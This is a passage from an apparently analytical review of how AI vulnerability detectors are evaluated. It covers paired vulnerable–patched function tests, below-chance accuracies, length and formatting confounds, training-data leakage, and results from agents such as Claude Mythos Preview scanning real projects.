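The datasets with higher validity rates also differ in other ways that could affect their results. They probably supplied more of BenchVul, so models trained on them may score well because the test resembles their training data. CleanVul has the highest validity rate, but is also the largest of the six, covers languages other than C and C++, and relies on a language-model filter similar to BenchVul's. Six datasets are too few to separate these effects. SafeCoder and TitanVul gave the two best results, but neither has a validity rate that can be compared with the others.

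A further experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of data quality. The team trained UniXcoder on all the public datasets combined, with duplicates removed, and it scored 0.556 in self-testing and 0.647 on BenchVul. Training on TitanVul, a smaller, filtered selection from the same sources, raised the BenchVul score to 0.767, so the filter must have removed pairs that were unhelpful or misleading for this test. BenchVul was filtered in a similar way, however, so part of the 0.12 gain may come from training data that look more like the benchmark. A test set that no language model had screened would show how much of the gain carries over to other code.

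## Accuracy below chance on vulnerable functions and their patches

The BigVul-trained model had an accuracy of 0.493 on BenchVul's real cases, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On a similar test, some detectors have scored far below 0.5, so they flagged patched functions more often than the vulnerable originals.

### What a pair holds constant

The two functions in a vulnerable–patched pair differ only by the fix. The patched `slice_size`, for example, has one extra line that rejects zero. Both versions have the same project, name and variables, and nearly all the same code, so many of the clues that raise self-testing scores are useless for telling them apart. A detector that recognises the Linux kernel, or has learned that image parsers often need security fixes, gives both versions the same answer and is right about one of them, so its accuracy on any set of pairs is 0.5.

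For the same reason, clues that both versions share can't push accuracy below 0.5. Only a clue that changes with the fix, such as an added check, extra length or different formatting, can do that.

### Six detectors trained on Devign

Risse and Böhme built the VulnPatchPairs dataset for this test. Devign contains functions from before each fix but not the patched versions, so they used Devign's commit records to extract the patched versions from the FFmpeg and QEMU repositories. VulnPatchPairs has about 26,200 functions, half of them patched. It keeps Devign's split, so its test set has the same vulnerable functions as Devign's and differs only in the safe ones.

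Their Algorithm 2 trains one copy of each model on Devign and another on the pairs, then tests both copies on both datasets. The table shows the accuracies.

| Model | Devign → Devign | Pairs → Devign | Devign → pairs | Pairs → pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.651 | 0.548 | 0.294 | 0.571 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.655 | 0.546 | 0.342 | 0.596 |
| UniXcoder | 0.693 | 0.546 | 0.414 | 0.616 |
| CoTexT | 0.673 | 0.575 | 0.503 | 0.607 |
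| PLBart | 0.633 | 0.572 | 0.524 | 0.598 |
| VulBERTa | 0.639 | 0.564 | 0.527 | 0.602 |
| Average | 0.657 | 0.559 | 0.434 | 0.598 |

The models trained on Devign average 0.657 accuracy when tested on Devign, but 0.434 on pairs of vulnerable functions and their patches. Training on pairs raises the accuracy on pairs to about 0.60, so models can learn to distinguish the two versions to some extent. Risse and Böhme note that the pair-trained models still beat random guessing on Devign, but three of the six are within 0.004 of the 0.544 accuracy that flagging nothing would give.

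The study also lists recall and false alarm rates, but these are inconsistent with the published accuracies. On a balanced test set, accuracy is the average of recall and one minus the false alarm rate. CodeBERT's published rates on the pairs, 0.589 and 0.849, would give an accuracy of 0.370, but the published accuracy is 0.294. VulBERTa's rates would give 0.723 instead of 0.527. For all six models, the rates imply a higher accuracy than the published one, as would happen if each figure were its best value over the ten training epochs (passes through the training data). Risse and Böhme say they used the highest accuracy over all epochs in another experiment. If they did so here, even CodeBERT's best epoch was far below chance.

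### What a score below chance means

Let *C* be the share of pairs in which a detector labels both versions correctly, and *R* the share in which it gets both wrong, clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the patched one. In every other pair, it gives both versions the same answer and is right about one of them. So

accuracy = ½ + ½(*C* − *R*)

For CodeBERT, 0.294 implies that *R* exceeds *C* by 0.412. It therefore reversed at least 41% of the pairs.

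Chance variation can't produce this result. With *n* pairs, the standard error of the accuracy of a detector with no preference for either version is ½√((*C* + *R*)/*n*). *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* reports that the test set has 1,146 pairs after exact duplicates are removed. For coin flips, *C* and *R* are both 0.25, so the standard error is 0.010. The largest possible standard error is 0.015, and even by that measure CodeBERT's accuracy is about 14 standard errors below 0.5. The accuracies of GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder are also too far below 0.5 to be the result of guessing.

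The other three models are much closer to chance. VulBERTa's 0.527 is 2.6 standard errors above the 0.5 expected from coin flips, but that is weak evidence of skill if it is the best of ten epochs. The 0.493 on BenchVul may also be no different from guessing. Even if all of BenchVul's roughly 1,250 pairs were real cases, the standard error for coin flips would be 0.010, which is larger than the 0.007 shortfall.

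CodeBERT's accuracy on VulnPatchPairs is reliably below 0.5, which shows that the model responds to some cue that goes with the "vulnerable" label in Devign but with the repaired version in VulnPatchPairs. Reversing all its answers would raise its accuracy on the pairs to 0.706, higher than any of the six models achieved in self-testing. The reversed model still wouldn't be a useful detector, because its accuracy on Devign would be 0.349.

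### Label errors

Many Devign labels are wrong, and VulnPatchPairs inherits them. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable and found that 68 were vulnerable, 23 were not and 9 were unclear. Ding and colleagues applied a stricter standard to VulnPatchPairs and judged only 36% of the vulnerable labels correct.

These errors limit how well a good detector can score, but they don't explain scores below 0.5. A perfect detector still matches one of the two labels in a faulty pair, so with 36% genuine pairs its accuracy would be 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68.

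By the same calculation, a detector that reversed every genuine pair and was right on half of the others would score 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32. CodeBERT scored slightly lower, at 0.294. If the 36% figure is right, CodeBERT must also have tended to pick the older version as "safe" in pairs where the commit repaired no flaw, so it is probably detecting a general effect of editing code.

### Longer functions after the fix

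Function length predicts PrimeVul's labels about as well as a trained CodeBERT does, with longer functions more likely to be labeled vulnerable. But patches usually add code, so when a vulnerable function is compared with its patched version, length usually favors the wrong one. Bian and colleagues found that ranking by length alone puts the vulnerable version higher only 13.6% of the time, counting ties as half.

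Four small code models trained on PrimeVul each estimated the probability that a function was vulnerable, for both the vulnerable and patched versions in 564 test pairs. The vulnerable version received the higher probability in 41.9% of pairs for CodeBERT, 42.3% for CodeT5, 42.7% for UniXcoder and 45.6% for GraphCodeBERT. All four 95% intervals lie below 50%, but they don't include variation between training runs because each model was trained only once. When the fix lengthened the function by no more than 2%, the figures were between 49% and 56%. When it lengthened the function by more than 15%, they were between 19% and 32%.

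Large fixes also change more of the code's content, so the team tested length separately. They took 133 pairs in which the patched version was longer and inserted comments into the vulnerable version at the place of the fix. The comments don't affect what the program does. The table shows how often the vulnerable version had the higher probability.

| Model | No padding | Real comments, equal length | Real comments, twice the added length | Hyphens only, equal length |
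|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 12% | 83% | 91% | 28% |
| UniXcoder | 28% | 49% | 59% | 36% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 22% | 56% | 70% | 24% |
| CodeT5 | 19% | 77% | 89% | 84% |

The real comments came from other functions, and the team had removed any that mentioned checks, errors or fixes. When the team added the same comments to both versions, the vulnerable version still ranked higher in only 20% to 33% of pairs. So the comments had a large effect only when they changed which version was longer.

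Bian and colleagues conclude that length is the main cause of the reversals in these pairs. The evidence is strong for CodeT5, which responded to any of the comments, even rows of hyphens. But hyphens barely affected GraphCodeBERT and only modestly affected UniXcoder and CodeBERT. These three models seem to respond partly to the content of the extra text, not just its length. The 133 pairs were also unusually prone to reversal.

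A further experiment shows how the training data create the problem. When CodeBERT was trained on BigVul with patched functions included as safe examples, it ranked the vulnerable version higher in 60.2% of pairs. Without the patched functions in training, the figure was 47.8%. It fell to 45.3% when the team also strengthened the link between length and vulnerability by removing some of the shorter vulnerable functions. F1 on the ordinary test set was 0.572 before these changes and 0.571 after both, so testing on the same dataset would not have revealed the difference.

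Devign has no patched versions either, so length could have skewed the predictions of the models that Risse and Böhme tested. Nobody appears to have repeated the padding experiment on Devign. Length alone seems too weak to explain CodeBERT's score. A detector reverses a pair only if the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of its threshold, and a few extra lines would have to cause this in at least 41% of pairs.

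### Differences in how the code was extracted

The vulnerable functions in VulnPatchPairs are copied from Devign, while Risse and Böhme extracted the patched ones from the repositories. If the two procedures handled spacing or comments differently, a detector could respond to those differences instead of the fix.

Other datasets also contain such traces. Bian and colleagues found spaces at the ends of lines in 59% of the BigVul functions that fixing commits had changed, but in only 2.3% of unchanged functions. If these spaces are as common in vulnerable functions as in changed functions generally, flagging every function that has them would give an F1 of about 0.60 on BigVul, close to the 0.629 that Ding and colleagues measured for CodeBERT. BigVul must contain other clues, because CodeBERT still reached an F1 of 0.572 after Bian and colleagues removed the spaces.

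Models trained on VulnPatchPairs averaged only 0.598, which is evidence against a simple formatting difference between the vulnerable functions and their patches. If formatting reliably separated the two, the models would have learned to use it and scored close to 1.

CodeBERT's result is hard to explain. If the answers of its Devign-trained version were reversed, it would score 0.706 on the pairs, so CodeBERT can separate them that well. Yet it reached only 0.571 when trained directly on pairs. Neither length nor formatting obviously accounts for this, and an error in preparing or scoring the data is possible. The smaller effect that Bian and colleagues found on PrimeVul is better evidence that detectors can systematically pick the wrong version as the vulnerable one.

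### PrimeVul's four outcomes

Accuracy treats the two versions as separate test items. Ding and colleagues instead assign each PrimeVul pair one of four outcomes: both labels right, both versions labeled vulnerable, both labeled not vulnerable, or the labels reversed. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs with both labels right. The table shows results for some of the models they trained and for GPT-4, which they prompted without further training.

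| Model | Training data → test pairs | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | BigVul → BigVul | 22.6% | 48.3% | 27.8% | 1.2% |
| CodeBERT | BigVul → PrimeVul | 0.4% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 0.7% |
| CodeBERT | PrimeVul → PrimeVul | 1.8% | 11.4% | 86.2% | 0.7% |
| CodeGen2.5 | PrimeVul → PrimeVul | 3.0% | 10.8% | 84.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4, two examples | none → PrimeVul | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% |
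| GPT-4, written reasoning | none → PrimeVul | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Coin flips (expected) | – | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

CodeGen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, had the highest paired accuracy of the five models trained on PrimeVul. It got 17 of the 564 pairs right and reversed 11, a difference that could be chance. CodeT5 got six right and reversed seven. These models gave both versions the same answer in at least 95% of pairs, so their accuracy on the individual functions was almost exactly 0.5. Lu and Lagaisse also measured paired accuracies of 0% to 0.76% for trained detectors on recent vulnerabilities.

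On BigVul pairs, by contrast, all five models did much better than chance. They labeled both versions correctly in 23% to 41% of pairs and swapped the labels in fewer than 4%. The BigVul-trained models could no longer separate the two versions on PrimeVul, where they labeled almost every function safe.

### The chance level of paired accuracy

Flipping a separate coin for each function gets, on average, half of the functions right and a quarter of the pairs fully right. A detector that flags everything also has an accuracy of 0.5 on individual functions, but its paired accuracy is zero, as *MetaVul* (2026) points out. A paired accuracy of 10%, though below the coin's 25%, therefore doesn't imply that accuracy on individual functions is below 0.5, as CodeBERT's 0.294 is.

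The comparison with a coin is also misleading because chance accuracy on pairs depends on how often the guesser flags functions. A guesser who flags each function with probability *p* has a paired accuracy of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but 0.09 at *p* = 0.1. The guesser reverses pairs, flagging only the patch, at the same rate. *AEGIS* subtracts the share of reversed pairs from the share classified correctly, which gives a score with a chance level of zero at any flag rate.

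GPT-4 with written reasoning was probably slightly better than guessing, though still a poor detector. It got 73 pairs right and reversed 47, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if it could not tell the versions apart. Ding and colleagues instead concluded that GPT-4 could not beat random guessing even with written reasoning, because it got 12.9% of pairs right, below the 22.7% they recorded for a random guesser.

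The net score also distinguishes two results from Ievtushenko and colleagues that have similar paired accuracy. Their CodeBERT got just under 20% of pairs right both on unseen projects and on later CVEs, but its accuracies on individual functions imply that it reversed 15.5% of the pairs from unseen projects and only 5.0% of those from later CVEs.

### Newer language models

In September 2026, *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* reported paired results for 68 language models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. Sixty-one of the models had between 1.5 billion and 36 billion parameters. The researchers used the other seven through online services, and most of those were larger. Only three of the 68 models had a paired accuracy above 0.25, the value expected from coin flips. The net score was indistinguishable from zero for 37 models and clearly positive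 for 30. The highest net score was 0.22, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.61 on individual functions.

Of the 68 models, one had a net score slightly but significantly below zero, which is about as many as chance would produce. Systematic reversal therefore doesn't seem to be a general weakness of prompted language models. Seven of the models also labelled 200 pairs from VulnPatchPairs, with accuracies between about 0.505 and 0.55. Unlike CodeBERT, these seven had not been trained on Devign's labels.

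The detectors' most common failure was giving a vulnerable function and its patch the same answer. GPT-5.2 flagged both as vulnerable in 82% of the 1,000 pairs and classified both correctly in 11%. It still had the highest F1 of the seven detectors, 0.67, which is the same score a detector would get by flagging every function.

Models can score poorly even when their internal activations contain a usable difference between the two versions. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the internal activations of each of 67 models. For the median model, the classifier ranked the vulnerable version higher in 78% of pairs of nearly equal length. For the six models with a direct comparison across all pairs, the written answers ranked the versions correctly only 50% to 57% of the time. However, the classifier was close to chance on pairs where the fix had removed code, so it had mostly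 learned to recognise the kind of code that fixes add.

Training on pairs helps but doesn't remove the problem. *PatchCon* (2026) trains a 125-million-parameter model to separate vulnerable functions from their patches. The model reversed the labels on 12% of the test pairs, more than any other model in the comparison, though most of its failures came from giving both versions the same label. A low reversal rate isn't a sign of skill, because models that flag nearly everything as vulnerable also reverse few pairs.

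The highest published result on PrimeVul's pairs is much better, at 64% of 435. It comes from a system of several AI agents that first works out how the code is supposed to behave.

### Whether the test is too hard

Developers who scan a project rarely have to choose between two versions of the same function. Most safe functions look nothing like the vulnerable ones, and a tool that ranks functions by risk could help reviewers find vulnerable code even if it can't distinguish a vulnerable function from its patched version. PrimeVul's test is especially hard because it includes only pairs that share at least 80% of their text.

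Bian and colleagues provide some support for this objection. Their method, CFVul, trains CodeBERT to give the vulnerable version a higher probability of being vulnerable than its patch, and reduces the influence of length. CFVul raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 41.9% to 59.4%, but F1 on the full PrimeVul test set fell from 0.225 to 0.193. Ignoring length can therefore make a detector less useful in practice.

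Ding and colleagues reply that many real fixes are small, such as a corrected buffer size or an added check, so detectors need to be sensitive to small changes. Patched functions are also ordinary code that stays in the project for years. If a detector still flags `slice_size` after a developer adds the line that rejects zero, the developer has nothing left to fix, and the false alarm returns with every scan.

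Missing context is a stronger objection, which Ding and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has measured how well people do on the 1,000 pairs that the 68 models labelled. If a detector can't decide without seeing a function's callers, it would guess or give both versions the same answer, and its accuracy would be near 0.5. Missing context could therefore explain many of the low paired scores, but not CodeBERT's 0.294.

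The yes-or-no format can also hide what a language model has detected. Claude Opus 4.8 got only 18% of the 1,000 pairs right. Yet in Liu and Böhme's test, which asked for descriptions of possible flaws, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 told the two versions apart for 33 of 50 functions. The two tests used different code, but they also scored answers differently. The paired test counts it as a failure when a model detects that the known flaw is gone but still answers "vulnerable" because it flags another possible flaw.

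## Tests on vulnerabilities disclosed after training, including language models

A researcher who trains a small classifier from scratch can check whether a test function was in the training set. Language models are also pretrained on large amounts of public text and code, which developers rarely describe in detail. The functions in BigVul or PrimeVul, the commits that fixed them and the CVE records that explain the flaws were online before most current models existed. Splitting PrimeVul into training and test sets controls which functions are used for fine-tuning, but not which were in the pretraining data. A second public dataset may have been in the pretraining data too, so a test on it may not be independent either.

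### How much leakage there is

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. They judged that 47 (65%) had leakage or probably did. For 27 of the 47, the evidence was indirect (for example, the test data had been online before the cut-off date of the model's training data), and nobody knows whether those models were trained on the test data.

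The team also measured the effect of leakage by adding 20% of the test data to the fine-tuning data, which raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11. Leakage through pretraining probably has a weaker effect per function, because the code and its CVE description may appear in separate places in the pretraining data, with nothing to connect them.

Shared CVE numbers are a poor measure of leakage. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) found no measurable gain on CVEs that also appeared in the fine-tuning data. In the cases it verified, the fine-tuning data didn't include the vulnerable function being tested, only safe versions or different functions from the same CVE. It estimates that 84% of the apparently contaminated samples gave the model nothing useful to memorise. These results cover only fine-tuning data that researchers could inspect, so they don't show what models remember from pretraining.

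Researchers can also look directly for signs of memorisation. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested agents that separate real warnings from false ones in the output of static analysis tools. Given only the names of cases from a public Java benchmark, three models guessed the labels with 49.8% to 51.6% accuracy, so they had not memorised which label went with each name, though they might still have recognised the code. A search of 15,636 agent records for phrases such as "I've seen this before" found none, but a model can use what it remembers without mentioning it.

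### Why dates are an imperfect safeguard

The main safeguard is to test a model on vulnerabilities disclosed after its training cut-off. This is stricter than splitting one dataset by date, which doesn't account for what the model saw in pretraining, but it can fail in at least three ways.

Disclosure often comes late, and developers may discuss or fix a bug in public months before it gets a CVE number. *Automating the Detection of Code Vulnerabilities by Analyzing GitHub Issues* (2025) excluded 3% of its data because the bug reports predated the model's cut-off, although the vulnerabilities were disclosed afterwards. *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (2025) checked that both the disclosure and the fixing commit came after the cut-off, but only 25 CVEs in its test set were recent enough to use.

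The code may also be much older than the report, so a model's training data may include a flawed function but not the disclosure of its flaw. Familiarity with the project can still help. *CVE-Factory* (2026) found that models were worse at repairing vulnerabilities disclosed after their release, mainly because they were less familiar with those repositories. Qwen3-Coder took 10.3 steps on average to make its first successful edit on these vulnerabilities, compared with 6.4 on those disclosed earlier. Old code can even mislead a trained detector, because the training data may label a function with an unreported flaw as safe.

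Finally, companies update models without changing their names. Evertz and colleagues tested several versions of GPT-4 on hate speech and found that recall ranged from 41% to 82%. If an update adds newer training data, the published cut-off is out of date. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) could not establish its models' exact cut-offs. It argues that there was no sign of leakage because every model missed the vulnerability with the earliest disclosure date. But missing that one is weak evidence that the other vulnerabilities were absent from the training data.

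### Scores before and after the cut-off

If memory inflates a model's score, the score should fall on vulnerabilities disclosed after its training cut-off. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested this on agents that reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel, which is a different task from detecting them. One model succeeded on 28 of 58 older cases (48.3%) and 19 of 42 newer ones (45.2%). A second model succeeded on 58.6% of the older cases and 52.4% of the newer ones. The margin of error on each difference is about 20 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

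Two studies of detection also found little change. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found no significant difference between older and newer CVEs in how often models reasoned wrongly. The detector in *LLMxCPG* scored 0.600 in accuracy and 0.617 in F1 on CVEs from 2025, similar to its results on an older dataset. The similarity suggests that the detector was not relying on memory, but if half the test set was vulnerable, flagging every sample as vulnerable would give a higher F1.

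Even a large study could be hard to interpret. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found in *Test of Time* that, on general language-model benchmarks, the drop in scores after the training cut-off depends on how researchers write the questions. One programming benchmark showed a clear drop, which disappeared when a language model reworded the same problems. A steady score therefore doesn't rule out leakage, and a drop may have other causes, such as newer vulnerabilities being harder or coming from less familiar projects.

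### VentiVul: 200 vulnerabilities from 2025

Lu and Lagaisse built their VentiVul dataset from CVEs disclosed from 1 May 2025 onwards. They read the records in date order and kept the first 100 suitable ones for Linux and the first 100 for Chromium. Each needed a traceable fix to C or C++ code without too many unrelated changes. The dataset has 263 vulnerable–patched pairs, plus the other functions in the same files, which count as safe. Of the 13,326 functions, 2.0% are vulnerable, so flagging every function as vulnerable gives an F1 of 0.039.

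They tested the versions of the detectors ReVeal and LineVul that they had trained for their cross-dataset comparison. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published scores.

| Detector and training data | Recall | False alarm rate | F1 | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal, Juliet | 62% | 54% | 0.040 | 4.6% |
| ReVeal, Devign | 99% | 90% | 0.039 | 0.8% |
| ReVeal, BigVul | 24% | 8% | 0.087 | 5.3% |
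| ReVeal, ICVul | 94% | 95% | 0.035 | 0% |
| LineVul, Juliet | 81% | 71% | 0.044 | 1.5% |
| LineVul, Devign | 100% | 99% | 0.039 | 0% |
| LineVul, BigVul | 35% | 18% | 0.069 | 2.3% |
| LineVul, ICVul | 65% | 58% | 0.043 | 5.3% |

Most of these detectors flagged vulnerable functions somewhat more often than safe ones. The BigVul-trained ReVeal did best, flagging 24% of vulnerable functions and 8% of safe ones. But no detector labelled both the vulnerable and fixed versions correctly in more than 5.4% of pairs, so whatever they detected was usually still there after the fix. ReVeal's results also come mostly from Linux. Its preparation step fails on some code, and judging by the published percentages, it covered 97 of the Linux CVEs but only 14 of the Chromium ones.

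LineVul trained on BigVul had an F1 of 0.91 on BigVul and 0.069 here. The lower prevalence explains very little of the drop, because the detector would still have had an F1 of about 0.88 with its original recall and false alarm rate. Unfamiliar projects don't explain it either, since Chromium and Linux are two of BigVul's largest sources. The detector flagged at least one vulnerable function for 76 of the 100 Chromium CVEs and for none of the Linux ones.

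The same detector also missed more than 90% of the vulnerable functions in Devign and ICVul, which contain older code, so its failure on VentiVul may not be due to the newer dates of the vulnerabilities. The VentiVul results confirm that the detector fails outside its own dataset, but they don't show that recent vulnerabilities are harder to find than old ones.

### Four language models on VentiVul

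Lu and Lagaisse also tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mistral-Small-24B. The models came out between June 2024 and April 2025. Each one labelled the functions with three prompts.

F1 ranged from 0.008 to 0.054 when unreadable answers counted as wrong. Among readable answers only, the highest was 0.082. Mistral, given a few labelled examples in its prompt, had the best paired result, with 5.75% of pairs right, or about 15 of 261. Lu and Lagaisse acknowledge that dates cannot fully rule out contamination, but having seen these vulnerabilities in training would more likely have raised the models' scores than lowered them.

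The test gave the models little chance to analyse the code. They received one function at a time, with instructions not to make assumptions about missing context, and could write at most 384 tokens. One prompt listed points to consider, such as missing validation, but the requested output was still only a label. Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, was off.

These results apply to quick judgements by models with 16 to 32 billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Evertz and colleagues found that 47% of the papers they reviewed extended findings from particular models to others without enough testing. Applying the VentiVul results to current frontier agents would repeat that mistake.

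### Twenty vulnerabilities from 2024

In *It Only Gets Worse*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven trained detectors on 20 CVEs disclosed in 2024, from four widely used open-source projects. SySeVR found the fewest, two (10%), and PDBERT, which starts from a pretrained model, found the most, 11 (55%). The paper concludes that pretrained models generalise better to new vulnerabilities.

All 20 samples are vulnerable, however, so the test can't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. In another of the team's experiments, on a larger set of mostly older code where 12% of samples were vulnerable, the published scores imply that SySeVR flagged about 13% of safe samples and PDBERT about 5%. If those rates also held for the 2024 projects, SySeVR found no more of the new vulnerabilities than chance, while PDBERT did much better. But false alarm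 rates can change greatly between datasets, and PDBERT's 55% detection rate has a margin of error of about 22 points.

### Searching for bugs that nobody has reported

By late 2026, the strongest systems for finding vulnerabilities are agents that read a whole repository, run the program to test suspected vulnerabilities, and write a report. They no longer give yes-or-no answers about single functions. An agent that searches the project can find a caller that already rejects zero, which a function-level detector cannot see.

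*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic evaluated one such model. Mythos Preview already scored at or near the maximum on most of the company's existing benchmarks, and tests on known bugs made it hard to tell whether the model was finding the bugs or remembering them. The team therefore gave it real projects, on machines without internet access, and asked it to find vulnerabilities. A second run of the model then checked each report and discarded trivial ones.

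The team argues that a model cannot have memorised a bug that nobody knew about. This is a stronger safeguard than a cut-off date because it still works when the code is old. One of the bugs had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, so the model may well have been trained on the code, but not on a report of the flaw. The safeguard fails if the bug was already known, and some of Anthropic's confirmed finds later turned out to have been reported before. A model may also have learned from a similar bug in another project, but applying that knowledge to new code is a form of generalisation.

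Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, and also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% to be real vulnerabilities and 62.4% to be real and of high or critical severity, so the model overrated the severity of about three in ten of the real vulnerabilities.

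Anthropic (2026) publishes newer totals on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard, which cover all severities and several Claude models.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 (94.2% of those checked) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

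The 94.2% applies to the 17% of candidates that outside firms have checked. Anthropic gives priority to severe findings, so the checked candidates are not a random sample. The confirmed findings include bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check. "Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer replied. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure, but they take a long time to appear.

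### Whether Mythos Preview is better at finding bugs

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on these benchmarks, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI regards this as a clear jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

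The practical gain in finding flaws is less clear, partly because no public benchmark for that task was still hard enough to separate the best models. Twenty-one notable organisations disclosed many more severe vulnerabilities after the model's release, reaching 262% above the 2025 level in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with as much spending.

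The same confounder affects a comparison that Anthropic cites. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. To attribute the difference to the model, Mozilla would have had to run both models on the same Firefox version with the same budget.

Results were much more modest on curl, a data-transfer tool whose developers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding bugs, and that Mythos Preview's advantage may be more in reporting fewer false positives and judging severity better.

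Total CVE counts can't settle the question. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found 2.3 times as many CVE records in 2026 as in 2025. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records in each quarter credit an AI system with the discovery, although other records may omit that credit.

### What confirmed bugs can and cannot measure

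A confirmed new bug shows that a system can find at least some real flaws that were not disclosed in its training data. The share of reports that reviewers confirm is the system's precision. Lbath and colleagues use precision because reviewers can check every report, but nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a system missed in real software. If an agent reports ten bugs and nine are real, its precision is 0.90. Its recall, the share of all vulnerabilities that it found, is 0.45 if the project contains 20 vulnerabilities but 0.045 if it contains 200.

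High precision is no longer unique to restricted models. Lbath and colleagues cite an agent running on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro whose reports on one production codebase were 94.5% correct in October 2026. But precision also depends on the code being scanned, just as it depends on the proportion of vulnerable code in a labelled dataset. Reviewers confirmed more than 90% of the findings they checked from Anthropic's scans, but only one of five from curl, where other tools had already found many of the easier bugs.

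Precision also doesn't measure the false alarm rate. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, warns that models asked to find bugs will report some "whether the code has any or not", though it considers Mythos Preview a clear improvement. Measuring the false alarm rate directly would require code known to have no vulnerabilities, which reviewers can rarely establish for a large project.

Recall can be measured only on known vulnerabilities, so contamination is again a problem. *Antiproof* (2026) assembled 20 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited and that became public in 2025 and 2026. Only some of the models it tested had training cut-offs before those dates, and with 20 cases the margin of error on recall can reach 22 percentage points.
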